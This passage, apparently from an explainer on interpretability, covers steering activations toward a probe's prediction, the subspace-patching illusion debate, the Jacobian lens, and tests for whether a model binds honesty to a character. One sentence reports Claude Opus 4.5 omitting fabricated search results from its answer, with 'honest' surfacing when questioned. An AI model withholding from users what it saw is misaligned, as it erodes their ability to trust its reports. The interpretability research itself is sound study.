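Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering. They used lists of six pairs rather than eight, followed by 256 tokens resembling computer code. For each task, they calculated the average activation $\mu$ at the end of the question. When the probe predicted one task, $\hat{c}$, and the model answered with another, $e$, they changed the activation $h$ to

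$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e\rVert}$$

This moves the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the activation's length. The formula does not use the correct answer, and it leaves the activation unchanged when the probe and the model agree.

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table shows five of them. Its last three columns give the share of each model's errors that steering corrected when the target was the probe's prediction, a random direction or the correct answer.

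| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected: probe's prediction | Errors corrected: random direction | Errors corrected: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52% | 18% | 100% |

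The random vectors corrected far fewer errors, so the direction mattered. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the correct answer fixed only 18% of errors, which suggests that the chosen layer had little influence on the model's answers. Steering also caused new mistakes when the probe was wrong, making between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers incorrect, depending on the model.

These results are good evidence that the probe's predictions are useful, but weaker evidence about binding. The steering vector is the difference between two tasks, so adding it pushes the model towards saying a particular word. Steering could work even if the vector contained no information about which entity has the task. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal that the probe detected.

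A vector for binding should change which character the model assigns a trait to, without changing the trait itself. To compute one, researchers could average the activations over many stories in which the first character is honest, then subtract the average over stories in which the second character is honest. Adding this vector should make the model more likely to name the first character when asked "Who is honest?", without affecting its answer to "Is anyone honest?"

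The method may also depend on careful tuning. In another implementation, Ravulapalli and colleagues used a fixed layer on eight smaller models. Steering corrected 25% to 59% of the errors in four Pythia models, compared with 7% to 14% for random vectors. It never corrected more than 19% in the other four models. The probe also did little better than the baseline on errors when a later instruction had replaced the original pair, so it might fail on a story that first says Mara handed in the wallet and then corrects this to Tom.

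Other researchers have found that accurate probes do not lead to better answers. According to Ravulapalli and colleagues, Basu and colleagues (2026) reported this on a clinical task. Their paper, *Interpretability without actionability*, describes the models' internal representations as near-perfect in its subtitle. Roy and colleagues (2026) likewise found that steering failed to correct hallucinations.

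The tasks and methods differ in several ways. For example, *Legible Failures* chose a separate target for every text rather than using one general direction. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not repeat the other experiments, so it is unclear which difference matters. For now, the safest conclusion is that steering can correct some errors on simple lists. If steering failed to correct an error about Tom, the model might still have an accurate record of him.

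### When patching part of an activation is misleading

Some methods replace only certain directions within an activation, called a *subspace*. For example, Trinley and colleagues used a learned rotation to find how models choose pronouns. Replacing a subspace is more precise than copying a whole activation, but researchers disagree about how far to trust it.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use that subspace for the task. Their argument involves one direction that varies with the property of interest but has no effect on later layers, and a second, dormant direction that could affect the output but does not vary with the property in ordinary texts.

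In an invented example with two numbers, suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$ after honest behaviour and $(0, 0)$ after neutral behaviour. Later layers ignore the first number. The second is always 0 in ordinary texts, but would make the model say "honest" if it rose. A researcher now patches the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the honest text into the neutral one:

$$h' = h_{\text{neutral}} + \big((h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{neutral}})\cdot v\big)\,v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

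The second number has risen from 0 to ½, so the model may now output "honest". But copying either number alone would have no effect, and neither would copying the whole activation. The patch turned a difference in the ignored number into a change in the second number, which activated a pathway that was dormant in both texts. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect can easily find one that combines the two numbers in this way.

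Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a mathematical example and in two language tasks. They also described a case in which the method worked as intended.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good explanation. Networks often spread information over many directions, and later layers may not use some of them, so a subspace can include unused directions and still represent something the model uses.

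Researchers studying Mara and Tom can guard against the problem without settling the dispute. They can check whether copying the whole activation has a similar effect, and whether the patched values stay within the range found in ordinary stories. Both checks would reveal the problem in the example above. Instead of searching for the most effective direction, they can also use the difference between the average activations for honest and neutral texts. A dormant direction has the same average in both, so the subtraction removes it.

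### Lists of words from the Jacobian lens

Probes detect only the traits that researchers train them on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which needs no list of traits. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

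To build it, they measured how small changes to an activation at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over token positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix $W_U$ then converts this into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

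$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens can show a concept that the text only implies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens's list for the middle layers included "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens might likewise show "honest" after the wallet sentence.

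If "honest" also appeared at the end of Tom's sentence, the list would not show whose trait it was. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model connects them. Dawlah and colleagues similarly found that the part of the activations that such lists cover contains little readable information about who did what to whom.

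The word might refer to the model's own reply rather than to a character. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer. When the user asked whether it had seen them, "honest" and "truth" appeared on the list at the question mark. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards candour in the model's reply.

None of their main experiments tests which of several characters has a trait. The closest ones measure how many words from a list are present at once. In a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared in the results at any given comma when the researchers combined all the relevant layers, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. If the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole set appeared after the first few, including words the model had not yet read. A word's presence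 therefore does not show that the text has mentioned it. By analogy, "honest" could appear at Tom's full stop because a related idea is active.

A word can also appear on the lists without affecting the answer. Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" on its lists both when it continued a Spanish passage and when it named the passage's language. Swapping the directions for "Spanish" and "French" changed the language it named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The activations may also contain information that doesn't appear on the lists, because these word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

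Gurnee and colleagues describe an experimental extension, the *oracle lens*, that produces phrases instead of single words. In a story about blackmail, one of its phrases was "blackmail him by revealing", which gives some information about who would do what to whom. A phrase such as "Mara is honest" would be more informative than "honest" alone. But the method requires training two additional models. Its phrases also account for only 31% of the variation in a rescaled version of the activations, so a phrase like "Mara is honest" would still need to pass the tests for binding.

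### Results that would justify the claim about Mara

No single result is enough to show that a model has bound honesty to Mara. The claim would be justified if the following results held across many stories, with names and behaviours that the probe had not encountered in training:

- **Answers:** The model attributes honesty to whoever hands in the wallet and finds no evidence about the other character, in all four combinations of name and order. The binding score is high and the spread score is close to zero.
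- **Activations on the story:** A probe for the current character's trait detects honesty after the wallet sentence but not after the bus sentence. It does much better than a probe trained with shuffled owners.
- **Activations on the question:** When only the name in the question changes, a probe at the end of the question changes from "honest" to "no evidence".
- **Patching:** Copying activations from a story in which Tom hands in the wallet changes the answer to "Who is honest?" from "Mara" to "Tom". The answer to "Is anyone honest?" stays the same.
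- **Steering:** A vector for the trait's owner moves the answer towards one character when researchers add it and towards the other when they subtract it. Random vectors of the same length and vectors for other traits have little effect.
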